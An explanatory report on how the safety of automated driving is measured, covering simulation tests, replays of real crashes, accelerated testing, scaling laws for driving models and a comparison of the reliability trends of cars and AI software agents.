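In a long test inside Gigaflow, the trained system averaged more than 3 million km (1.9 million miles), or 17.5 years of continuous driving, before it hit something or left the road. For comparison, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite an average of 829,000 km per police-reported crash for American drivers, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. Taken at face value, these figures make the system between 3.6 and 120 times better than human drivers.

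But the test was easier than the training. The researchers removed the random errors in how vehicles moved and the randomised traffic lights, cut the number of drivers in each world to 50 and let the system make decisions more often. They also made each driver perceive its own vehicle as slightly larger than it was, which left a safety margin. Every other driver was a copy of the same system, set to put safety first, so none were drunk or looking at a phone. The system also didn't have to recognise anything from camera images.

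The system's results in other traffic suggest how much these conditions matter. In Waymax it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes of eight seconds each. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute 182 of them to flaws in the benchmark, such as cars that swerved into the system's path or scenes that began with a collision, and consider the other five avoidable. The scenes total 98 hours, so five collisions is one every 20 hours, nearly 8,000 times the rate in the long test. The ratio overstates the difference, because the scenes probably contain more difficult interactions than ordinary driving and faulty traffic contributed to the five collisions. Still, the rate differs too much between the two simulators to be a forecast for the road.

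At such low failure rates, simulator errors also begin to matter. During development, rare programming bugs came to dominate the recorded incidents. For example, gaps less than a millimetre wide between lanes made cars appear to have left the road. The team had to fix these bugs before it could measure how well the cars drove.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that their work was entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. They say nobody should make claims about the physical world before transferring such a system to a real car. A group that hopes to make that transfer in Tartu, Estonia, describes its first steps in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). The group followed Gigaflow's approach with open software, but its models did not match Gigaflow's performance.

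### Replaying real crashes

Researchers can start from real crashes and ask what an automated driver would have done. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) did this for Chandler, Arizona, part of Waymo's first commercial service area. The researchers identified all 107 fatal crashes there between 2008 and 2017 and kept 72, excluding those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads with speed limits above 45 mph.

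An outside engineering firm reconstructed each vehicle's path and speed without knowing what the reconstructions were for. In simulation, Waymo then replaced one human driver at a time with its software. If the original driver was speeding, a Waymo that keeps to the limit would reach the junction later and miss the other car by luck. The researchers therefore adjusted the timing so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. The simulated Waymo started far enough away to drive normally, and the other vehicle took no evasive action.

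| Role of the driver that Waymo replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, who made the first unexpected move | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder, who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

The responder results are more informative than the perfect score for initiators. The initiator crashes began with someone running a red light, drifting out of a lane or turning across traffic, which Waymo designed its system not to do. In 20 of the 32 responder crashes it avoided, the system did not brake hard or swerve, often because it had slowed down early. In one of the four crashes it made less severe, it hit a turning car at 13 mph instead of 39, which reduced the estimated risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. With only 39 responder simulations, the measured avoidance rate of 82% is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 67% to 91%.

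In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's later road record fits this pattern, since many of its injury crashes probably involved other drivers hitting its cars from behind. This somewhat supports the simulation's prediction of which crashes would remain, but not its percentages.

The reconstructions may also omit surrounding traffic, such as a lorry that blocked the original driver's view, because police records rarely describe it. The simulated sensors perform at their average level, though real ones sometimes do worse. Most importantly, the study replays only crashes that humans had. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that an automated driver may cause kinds of crashes that humans don't.

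Waymo's test drives can reveal some of these. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how the company simulates what would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. It restarts the software from the car's position and speed at the moment of takeover and checks whether the car's new path crosses anyone else's recorded path. This addresses what share of takeovers would have ended in a collision, which Tesla's data on critical disengagements don't show.

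A simulation's result depends on assumptions about how other people would react. If the simulated car brakes harder than the test driver did, the vehicle behind may follow its recorded path straight through the car. Waymo then has to simulate how that vehicle's driver would have reacted, and an optimistic model of the reaction makes the system look safer.

Waymo also keeps a large set of dangerous situations for testing new software. The set for San Francisco and Phoenix had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them involving a pedestrian or cyclist, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). To look for gaps in the set, Waymo reviewed takeovers that had led to a collision in simulation. A pass rate on such a set can show whether a new version is better than the last one, but converting it into crashes per mile requires knowing how often each situation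 occurs on the road.

### Accelerated testing

Importance sampling makes that conversion possible. The tester makes dangerous events far more common than they are in reality, then gives each resulting crash a smaller weight to compensate:

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum of [crash(x) × p(x) / q(x)] over n simulated trips

Here x is everything that happens on a trip, and crash(x) is 1 if the car crashes and 0 otherwise. The probability of x is p(x) in real traffic and q(x) in the test. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls p/q the likelihood ratio and notes that choosing q well is the critical step.

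Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the driving system crashes on 1% of those trips and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per million trips. A tester could simulate ordinary traffic or make cut-ins happen on half of the simulated trips.

| | Ordinary traffic | Accelerated test |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trips with a cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Simulated trips | 100 million | 20,000 |
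| Trips with a cut-in | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 100 |
| Weight of each crash | 1 | 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Estimated crash rate | 100 / 100 million = 1 per million | 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000 = 1 per million |

The accelerated test gives the same answer with 5,000 times fewer trips. The problem is harder in real traffic, because thousands of details vary at once and the tester doesn't know in advance which combinations are dangerous. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that testers only need to change the behaviour of surrounding cars occasionally and can leave the rest of the traffic natural.

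In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to choose which nearby car should make a dangerous move, and when. Nearly all moments in ordinary traffic are harmless and don't help the network learn, so they trained it only on the critical ones. This removed 99.3% of the data in one preliminary experiment. The network failed to learn without this step.

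Their main simulation tested a driving model on 400-metre stretches of a two-lane highway. The crash rate was 1.58 per 10 million tests in natural traffic and 3.21 per 1,000 in adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times higher. After weighting, the two estimates agreed. To estimate the rate to within 30%, the researchers needed 190 million tests (47 million miles) in natural traffic and an average of 91,000 (about 23,000 miles) in adversarial traffic, about 2,100 times fewer. The number of tests fell by a smaller factor than the crash rate rose because the crashes have unequal weights, so each one contributes less information.

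The estimated crash rate is unbiased only for natural traffic as the simulator models it. If dangerous cut-ins in the example really happened on one trip in 2,000, the estimate would be five times too low, and simulating more trips would not correct it. An event missing from the simulator, such as a mattress falling off a lorry, adds nothing to the estimate, however often it causes real crashes. Accelerated testing therefore solves the mileage problem but still needs a realistic model of traffic.

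### Scoring the realism of simulated traffic

Waymo has run a public competition for such models. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduced its rules, which define realism as matching the full range of human behaviour. A model that always produces the most likely behaviour would therefore score badly.

A model receives about one second of a recorded scene and then simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. For each measured quantity, the scoring program uses the 32 simulations to estimate how probable the recorded outcome was. Suppose a real driver slows to 9 metres per second. If the driver's speed is close to that in 24 of the 32 simulations, the estimated probability is fairly high and the model scores well. If the driver continues at 14 metres per second in all 32, the model scores badly.

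The program combines these results into a realism score from 0 to 1. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) explains that the results cover how vehicles move, how close they come to one another and where they are on the road.

The last three rows of the table come from *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), and the others come from Cusumano-Towner and colleagues and from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). The first two scores are from different years of the competition, so only the last three are directly comparable.

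| Traffic model | Realism score |
|---|---|
| Gigaflow, self-play | 0.62 |
| SUMO, hand-written rules | 0.653 |
| Self-play without human data | 0.68 |
| Self-play with a small amount of human data | 0.725 |
| SMART, trained to imitate human drivers | 0.755 |

SMART had the highest realism score but collided more often and completed fewer trips than the self-play system trained with human data. Realism and safety are different goals, and a simulator needs other drivers who make human mistakes. But the score doesn't show whether those drivers make mistakes as often as people do. At 30 mph, a driver with the human crash rate in IIHS's study would have a police-reportable crash about once in 3.7 million eight-second clips, so a model could produce ten times too many crashes, or none, and its score would hardly change.

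### Generated worlds

Self-play simulators represent vehicles as boxes with known positions. To test a complete driving system, a simulator must also produce the data the system's sensors would record. World models, which are neural networks that simulate an environment and update it as the car moves, can generate this data without anyone building the scene by hand.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced the Waymo World Model, based on Google DeepMind's general-purpose Genie 3. It generates matching camera images and lidar data, the distance measurements from a laser scanner. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout and the other road users, or describe a change such as snow or nightfall in words. They can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

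Older methods reconstruct a recorded street in three dimensions, and the image breaks down when the simulated car goes somewhere the original car didn't record. A world model fills in the missing parts. Because Genie 3 was trained on a very large collection of videos, it can also generate scenes Waymo's fleet has never recorded, and the company's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road.

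This ability also makes the model hard to check. Waymo can compare a generated street with a recording of the same street, but it presumably has no lidar recording of an elephant. Stopping for the simulated elephant shows that the car's planning software responds sensibly once it detects a large obstacle. It is weaker evidence that the sensors would detect a real elephant at dusk. The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement.

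Waymo says its system has driven billions of miles in simulation. As with a crash count without mileage, we can learn little from that total unless we also know how the company chose the miles and how often the system failed.

### Sources of the sim-to-real gap

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a survey of the field, defines the sim-to-real gap as any difference between a simulated representation and its real counterpart. It also notes that a single test can combine simulated and real elements, for instance by putting a real car among virtual traffic.

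Sensors are the largest omission in self-play. *Pictura* (2026) observes that Gigaflow's drivers act on information that hardly any on-board sensor could supply. It proposes drawing the simulated road users as simple shapes from the driver's viewpoint, which is fast but leaves out appearance. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) also trains systems directly on camera-like images. Systems trained this way learn to drive from a limited viewpoint, but they would need more detailed images to learn to handle glare, dirt on the lens and misleading reflections.

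Other people's reactions are hard to simulate because they depend on what the automated car does. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play systems on real roads. Copies of one system can develop habits that work well among themselves but that a human driver would not expect, such as merging into very small gaps. Simple traffic models can be unrealistic in a different way, because the people in them may not react to the car at all. In nuPlan, four of the Gigaflow system's 15 collisions involved pedestrians who kept to their recorded paths and walked into the car while it was stopped or trying to avoid them.

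Simulated vehicles may also brake and steer differently from real ones. Gigaflow varies their size and responsiveness but uses the same simplified equations to move them all, and *TerraZero* (2026) criticises Gigaflow's uniform dynamics and synthetic maps. Even a detailed vehicle model may not have been tested in bad conditions. All the Chandler crashes with recorded road conditions happened on dry roads, so the study provides no evidence about braking on wet roads.

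The hardest part of the gap to measure is the events nobody included in the simulation. In the San Francisco power failure of December 2025, for example, the trouble arose because hundreds of Waymos sent confirmation requests to the same few helpers at once. A simulator that tests one car at a time cannot produce that failure, however realistic its images are.

### Comparing simulation with reality

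The most direct way to measure the gap between simulation and reality is to run the same driving system on the same task in both. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) reports such a comparison for two systems on a small-scale vehicle with a camera and a laser scanner. It compares how the vehicle moved, what it perceived and how it behaved in four set-ups: software alone, a physical vehicle connected to a simulation, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. Replacing simulated parts with real ones in stages helps show where a difference comes from. But the vehicle drove indoors, so the results don't show how well a simulator predicts behaviour in city traffic.

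Feng, Sun and colleagues tested a full-sized car running open-source Level 4 software on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan, while a simulator supplied the surrounding traffic. They report that accelerated testing was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster across their simulation and track experiments. The car's brakes, steering and tyres were real, but the other drivers were simulated, so the tests can't show whether people would have behaved as the simulated drivers did.

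A correlation between simulated and real results would help in ranking systems, but the simulated crash rates could still be wrong. Suppose three versions of a system have one, two and four crashes per million miles on the road, and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 in simulation. The correlation is perfect, so an engineer could use the simulator to choose the best version, but a regulator who relied on its crash rates would think every version ten times safer than it is. A correlation between two simulators, such as the one Cao and colleagues found between their two-stage score and nuPlan's closed-loop score, does not establish that either matches results on the road.

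At least one simulation has closely matched the absolute crash rate of a real place. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes NeuralNDE, a model of human traffic at a roundabout. Its simulated drivers had 12.5 crashes per 100,000 km, compared with 12.1 at the real roundabout, and the types and severity of the crashes also matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. This is much stronger evidence than a realism score, because it tests the rare events that matter for safety. But it covers only human drivers at one roundabout, and a match like this is most convincing when the developers have not used the same crash data to adjust the model.

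Validating a simulator for driverless cars would require a similar test with an automated driver. The developer would publish a predicted crash rate for one version of the software in one area before the cars drove there, then compare it with the actual rate. The prediction would need to be right for different types of crash, because overestimating rear-end collisions could otherwise cancel out underestimating collisions at junctions. The simulator would also have to make accurate predictions in a new city, since one adjusted to match Phoenix may fail in Atlanta.

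Waymo is well placed to do this. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how the company already estimates collision rates from simulated deployments and compares them with human benchmarks, though it considers neither simulation nor real driving sufficient alone. Its cars now drive about 50 million miles a quarter in the areas its safety reports cover. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that is about 34 crashes a quarter, enough to reveal whether a forecast was wrong by a factor of two.

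## How driving models improve with data and computing power

Scaling studies measure how a model's performance depends on the data and computing power used to train it, whereas crash rates and benchmark scores show how far a system has come by a certain date. Researchers train the same kind of model many times with different amounts of each, then fit a curve to the results. If the curve holds, a company can estimate the cost of the next improvement before paying for it.

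Driving models' prediction error falls steadily as data and computing power grow. In closed-loop tests, some models keep improving while others plateau early. None of the main studies measured how data or computing power affects miles between failures on the road.

### Waymo's study

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers, covering 5.6 million miles. The model receives five seconds of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights, but no camera images. It predicts how eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds, building each path from a fixed set of small movements, much as a language model builds a sentence word by word. The error measure, called cross-entropy loss, is low if the model gave a high probability to the movements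 that people actually made.

The researchers trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on seven computing budgets. On a fixed budget, a larger model gets through fewer examples, so each budget has a best model size:

best model size ∝ C^0.63

best number of training examples ∝ C^0.44

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. With ten times the compute, a company should train a model about 4.3 times as large on 2.8 times as many examples. At the same compute, the best driving model is about a fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs many examples to learn less common situations.

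With the best split, the error follows a power law plus a constant:

error = a × C^(−b) + floor

The floor is the error that remains however much compute Waymo adds. It may exist because people are unpredictable, in which case nobody can remove it. But Baniodeh and colleagues think the more likely causes are the limited dataset, overlapping training examples and the simplified description of each scene, all of which Waymo could improve.

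### What a lower error costs

If the error has no floor, reducing it by a fraction p multiplies the compute needed by (1 − p)^(−1/b), where b is the exponent of the power law relating error to compute. If b were 0.1, a 10% reduction would take 2.9 times the compute, and halving the error would take 1,024 times. If half the current error were irreducible, a 10% reduction in the total would mean removing 20% of the rest, which would take 9.3 times the compute.

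Three other studies report exponents for the amount of data. *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used 30,000 hours of driving from the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, divided into 4 million examples. *DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2025), from Cruise, used 120 million examples. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker Nvidia, trained a camera-based model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving. The last two columns are calculated from the fitted curves.

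| Study | Error measure | Fitted curve | Data for 10% less error | Data for half the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Distance from the human path | data^−0.188 | 1.75 times | 40 times |
| Huang and colleagues | Cross-entropy loss | data^−0.102 | 2.8 times | About 900 times |
| Naumann and colleagues | Distance from the human position after 3 seconds | data^−0.396, plus a floor | Out of reach | Out of reach |

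The first row also gives an estimate of the compute needed. Zheng and colleagues' largest dataset was 400 times the size of their smallest, and they trained on it with eight times as many GPUs for about 52 times as many steps. If each GPU did the same work per step, compute rose about 410 times, nearly in proportion to the data. Halving the error would therefore take roughly 40 times the data, or 1.2 million hours of driving, and roughly 40 times the compute.

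Nvidia's curve has the steepest exponent but flattens first. At 8,192 hours, about 93% of the error is already a floor that more data can't lower, so more data could reduce the total error by at most about 7%. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1% improvement would need about 4,000 more hours, a 3% improvement 29,000 more hours and a 5% improvement 273,000 more hours.

That floor was at least partly due to the model. When the researchers replaced its image network with one about twice as large, the model reached the same error with about 3,000 hours of data instead of 8,192. Extrapolation also underestimated how much data the original model needed. A curve fitted to results from up to 2,048 hours predicted that it would need 4,793 hours to reach the error it reached with 8,192.

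Larger models don't help if there is too little data to train them. Huang and colleagues tested models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but performance stopped improving at about 100 million parameters, even when the models were trained on all 120 million examples. They concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

### Whether the driving improves too

Baniodeh and colleagues also tested their models in simulation. They briefly trained each model to follow a route, then had it control a simulated Waymo for 30 seconds at a time. Some other road users repeated recorded movements, while others reacted. A model failed if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell along a similar curve to the prediction error and also had a floor.

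Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents its results as the first sign that more data and compute can improve performance in the real world. The evidence is weaker than this claim because the cars drove only in simulation. The failure count also includes driving too slowly or too assertively, as well as collisions, so it can fall without an equal fall in collisions. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that they tested too narrow a range of compute to establish a power law for closed-loop driving.

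Lower open-loop error may well be a useful sign of progress within a family of models but a poor way to choose between families. This may explain why the result from Baniodeh and colleagues seems to contradict Dauner and colleagues, who found that planners with better open-loop scores tended to drive worse. Dauner and colleagues compared planners of different designs, while Baniodeh and colleagues changed only the scale of one design.

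Closed-loop performance can stop improving even within a family. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highway routes with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance before the car left the road stopped improving at about 1 km after 256 hours of training data, although their fitted curve shows prediction error falling another 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours. In Zheng and colleagues' simulator, efficiency and navigation kept improving with more data, but gains in safety slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 examples.

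The design of the planner may explain part of the difference. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) compared two kinds of planner in CARLA. A planner that outputs a single path improved more slowly after about 8,000 training scenes. A diffusion planner, which produces a path by gradually refining random noise, was worse with little data but kept improving up to the largest dataset. When a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, a model trained to output one path may learn the average of the two routes, which goes straight into the obstacle. Waymo's model avoids this by sampling 128 paths before choosing one. But Zheng and colleagues' model also proposes several paths, and its safety gains still slowed.

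The training method can matter more than the amount of data. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the performance of models that imitated human drivers was levelling off at about 20,000 scenes. Models trained on at most 10,000 scenes by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions, had far fewer collisions, though their performance had nearly levelled off too.

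More training of the wrong kind can make a model more dangerous. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes extra training for AutoVLA on difficult scenarios. The model's rate of collisions with pedestrians in closed-loop tests rose from 36% to 75% after open-loop training, but was 12% after closed-loop training. More closed-loop training doesn't always help, however. *Lao Siji* (2026), which adapted the open-source driver-assistance system openpilot in simulation, reports no benefit from data selection, more simulated drives or longer training.

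### Average error and rare failures

Prediction error is an average over all driving, and most driving is easy. In Nvidia's data, 91.8% of the examples show a car keeping its lane and only 5.2% show a turn. The model's predicted final position was off by an average of 0.88 metres for lane keeping and 1.73 metres for turns. The overall average was 0.91 metres, close to the lane-keeping figure.

Dangerous situations are so rare that they barely affect a model's average error. The rare events in Waymo's WOD-E2E dataset make up about 0.03% of driving. If a model's error were ten times as large in these events as in ordinary driving, they would still account for only 0.3% of its total error. Halving the error in all of them would lower the average by 0.15%, which researchers could easily miss in a scaling study. Reducing the error by 10% in ordinary driving alone would lower the average by almost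 10%, though the car might crash just as often.

Companies can respond by collecting more examples of the situations their models handle badly. Zheng and colleagues doubled the number of examples of two difficult kinds of lane change and merging manoeuvre while keeping the total amount of data constant. The error in those situations fell by between 9.7% and 16.9%. According to their overall curve, doubling the entire dataset would reduce the average error by about 12%. A few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen examples can therefore reduce the error in one situation as much as millions of ordinary ones. However, the company has to know about the situation first, and these results came from open-loop tests.

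### The limits of onboard computers

A self-driving car has to react in time using the computer it carries, whereas a chatbot can take a minute to answer a hard question. Waymo's simulated car chose a new action every tenth of a second. A car at 60 mph travels 2.7 metres in that time, and would travel 27 metres if it took a second to decide.

A car's onboard computer limits how far a company can follow the scaling curves. By Waymo's exponents, 100 times the training compute calls for a model about 18 times as large, which would need roughly 18 times as much arithmetic for each prediction. A carmaker can't easily add that much computing power to cars it has already sold. If it keeps the model small and adds only data, it may reach a floor like Nvidia's.

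The company can also use onboard compute to sample more paths from a small model. Baniodeh and colleagues found that this made small models competitive with larger ones up to a certain amount of compute, beyond which a larger model performed better with the same compute. They consider the small size of the best driving models an advantage because small models respond quickly.

A large model can also help without running in the car. In a data centre, it has time to work out good plans for millions of recorded or simulated scenes, and engineers can train a smaller model to reproduce them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) confirms that the company uses such teacher and student models to make the best use of its onboard computers. Waymo doesn't disclose how much of the teacher's ability the student keeps, or whether the student does worse mainly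 in rare situations, for which a small model has the least capacity.

According to Waymo, models that combine images and language are good at interpreting unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand, but too slow to control the car. Waymo therefore feeds their output to a faster system that does the driving.

*DriveZero* (2026) describes a driver that was trained by reinforcement learning and receives exact positions, and a student that uses cameras. With additional simulated training data, the student scored 95.3 on the original NAVSIM test. It beat the human score of 94.8 only because it made faster progress. Its progress subscore was 92.5, and with full marks for everything else it would have scored about 96.9, so it must have lost points on safety or comfort.

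### What it would take to turn the curves into dates

Suppose failures per mile fell in proportion to C^(−b), with no floor. Miles between failures would then grow in proportion to C^b, and:

doubling time of miles between failures = doubling time of compute / b

If b were 0.188, the exponent Zheng and colleagues found for prediction error, and a company doubled its data and compute every year, miles between failures would double about every 5.3 years. To match METR's estimate of 20 months for Tesla, the company would have to double both in under four months. Tesla's inputs may have grown that fast for a while, but more likely, failures fall faster than average error or better designs and hardware produced much of the gain.

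A forecaster would need to know how quickly a specific type of failure becomes rarer in a fixed operating domain as the company's inputs, data and computing power, increase (the scaling exponent). They would also need to estimate the floor below which more inputs won't reduce the failure rate, and how fast those inputs are growing. They would have to estimate the effects of new training methods and onboard computers separately, because either can shift the whole curve relating failures to inputs.

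Data may be less scarce than the size of Waymo's study suggests. Waymo's driverless cars now cover 5.6 million miles in about ten days, but the study used only human driving. Baniodeh and colleagues also trained models only on the behavior of other road users that Waymo's cars had recorded. Ten miles of this data were as useful as two or three miles that included the safety driver's driving. At that rate, the 50 million miles Waymo drives in a quarter would be as useful as 10 to 15 million miles of demonstrations by safety drivers, about two or three times the study's dataset. Data from other kinds of vehicle may be less useful, since all the recordings came from Waymo's own cars.

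The exponent for real failures would be expensive to measure. A company could take several models from one scaling series and drive each on the same roads with a safety driver. Estimating a failure rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 failures. At Waymo's late-2010s rate of one disengagement per 12,000 miles, each model would have to drive about 1.2 million miles. Measuring injury crashes at Waymo's current rate would take about 143 million miles per model.

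## Does driving improve more slowly than digital agents, and why?

Most records from real roads show driving systems improving more slowly than AI agents that write software. METR's doubling time for Tesla's driver assistance is 20 months, which is about three times as long as its doubling time for software agents since 2019 and about seven times as long as the one since 2024. The second ratio falls to about three if the driving data also start in 2024. In simulation, driving systems have improved almost as fast as software agents have since 2019.

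Driving systems also have to meet a much higher standard before a company can remove the human. This explains why automation takes longer, but not why the failure rate falls more slowly.

### The measured rates

METR updated its software horizons in early 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The new doubling times are 196.5 days for the period since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. They depend on the choice of tasks, because the older set gave 165 days for the period since 2023. The lengths of the longest tasks are the least certain, because METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

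| System | What counts as a failure | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents on software tasks | Failed task | 2019–2025 | 6.5 months |
| AI agents on software tasks | Failed task | 2023–2025 | 4.3 months |
| AI agents on software tasks | Failed task | 2024–2025 | 2.9 months |
| Tesla FSD in METR's study | Disengagement, probably of any kind | To mid-2025 | 20 months |
| Tesla FSD in Roth's data | Critical disengagement | Mid-2022 to June 2026 | 12 months |
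| Tesla FSD in Roth's data | Critical disengagement | Mid-2024 to June 2026 | 8 to 9 months |
| Waymo's test cars in California | Disengagement | 2014–15 to 2017–19 | 13 months |
| Cruise's test cars in California | Disengagement | December 2017 to November 2019 | 10 months |
| Pony AI's test cars in California | Disengagement | December 2017 to November 2019 | 5 months |
| Waymo's driverless taxis | Injury crash, relative to human drivers | To June 2026 | No clear trend |
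| Best systems on Bench2Drive | Infraction or unfinished route, in simulation | June 2024 to November 2026 | 7.5 months |
| Waymo's paid rides | None, since rides measure the size of the service | May 2024 to March 2026 | 6.6 months |

METR's own comparison of software and Tesla driving is the closest to like for like, because it uses a 50% time horizon for both and covers overlapping periods. But METR bases its trends in other domains on models that set a record on release, whichever company made them, while its driving trend follows only Tesla, which was probably not the leader.

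Driving was also the only domain in the study with data from real use. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones, partly because developers can readily train on tasks that are simple to run and score. METR doesn't know whether benchmarks also overstate the rate of improvement.

On Bench2Drive, the best system's average number of failures per route, calculated with the constant-rate formula, fell from 1.11 in June 2024 to 0.076 in November 2026, so the distance between failures doubled every 7.5 months. The share of failed routes took longer to halve, about nine months, because a weak system can fail several times on one route. The 7.5-month doubling time is close to the 6.5 months for software benchmarks since 2019, but much longer than their 2.9 months since 2024.

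Tesla's record since mid-2024 is the real-road data that best matches the period of the recent software figures. From version 12.5 to 14.3, the distance between critical disengagements doubled 2.7 times in about 23 months. That is still about three times slower than the improvement in software since 2024, and most of the gain came with one release.

The Californian companies reported under the same rule, so their trends are roughly comparable with one another. They can't be compared with the trend for software agents over the same period, because METR's software series begins in 2019, when the monthly data on Cruise and Pony AI end.

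### Cars and agents on one scale

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple model of why agents fail more often on longer tasks. A long task contains many steps, and failing at any of them can end the attempt. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of human working time, each agent has a half-life, which equals its 50% time horizon:

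success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^(t / 50% horizon)

horizon at success rate p = 50% horizon × ln p / ln 0.5

If an agent fails at a constant rate and has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The same formula converts miles between disengagements into a time horizon, so it can put cars and agents on one scale.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. This is near the limit of what METR can measure, since its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes values above 16 hours as unreliable. By Ord's formula, the agent's horizon is 3.9 hours at 80% success, 10 minutes at 99% and about one minute at 99.9%.

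The next table applies the formula to driving. It assumes 30 miles per hour for Waymo and human drivers and 40 for Tesla's mix of city and highway driving.

| System and failure | Average time between failures | 50% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent: failed task | 17 hours | 12 hours | 1 minute |
| Tesla FSD 13.2: any disengagement | 1.8 hours | 75 minutes | 6 seconds |
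| Tesla FSD 14.3: critical disengagement | 44 hours | 30 hours | 2.6 minutes |
| Waymo in California: stop with remote help | 6.9 hours | 4.8 hours | 25 seconds |
| Waymo: police-reportable crash | 26,000 hours | 18,000 hours | 26 hours |
| Human driver: police-reportable crash | 8,200 hours | 5,700 hours | 8 hours |

In IIHS's study, Waymo had one police-reportable crash per 780,000 miles or so, which is one per 26,000 hours of driving. To match that rate, the software agent would have to fail 1,500 times less often, which would take 10.5 doublings. At the rate software agents have improved since 2023, that would take nearly four more years. A driving system has to be more reliable than a software agent before people will use it, because companies can use an agent that fails about twice in a working week, but nobody would accept a taxi that crashed that often.

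The comparison exaggerates the difference in ability, because a failed programming task is more like a car getting stuck than like a car crashing. If we count stops of at least two minutes with remote help as failures, Waymo's 50% horizon is only 4.8 hours, slightly below the 5.3 hours that METR estimated for the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is also rough, because the count of stops is an imperfect record of failures. A crash is more like an agent's mistake that does lasting damage, such as deleting a customer's records, and a time horizon doesn't measure how often that happens.

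### How reliable the one-minute figure is

The one-minute figure is extrapolated far beyond the data. The highest success rate for which METR reports horizons is 80%. It doesn't publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original study, found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Ord's formula gives a factor of about three, so agents may be less reliable on short tasks than the formula predicts.

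In February 2026, Ord revised his model in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used a curve with one more parameter, k:

success rate on a task of length t = 0.5^((t / 50% horizon)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant. The estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which would mean an agent becomes less likely to fail the longer it has worked. With k at 0.6, the 12-hour horizon shrinks to under one second at 99.9% success. METR's curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the curve with k at 0.6. Ord therefore calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

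*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that neither curve can be used to tell how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but the half-life is one hour for half of the tasks and 16 hours for the rest. The agent's 50% horizon across all tasks is then about three hours. It completes 25% of tasks that take 16 hours, although a single constant rate would predict 2.5%. The failure rate appears to fall over time only because the agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the tasks that remain are mostly easy ones.

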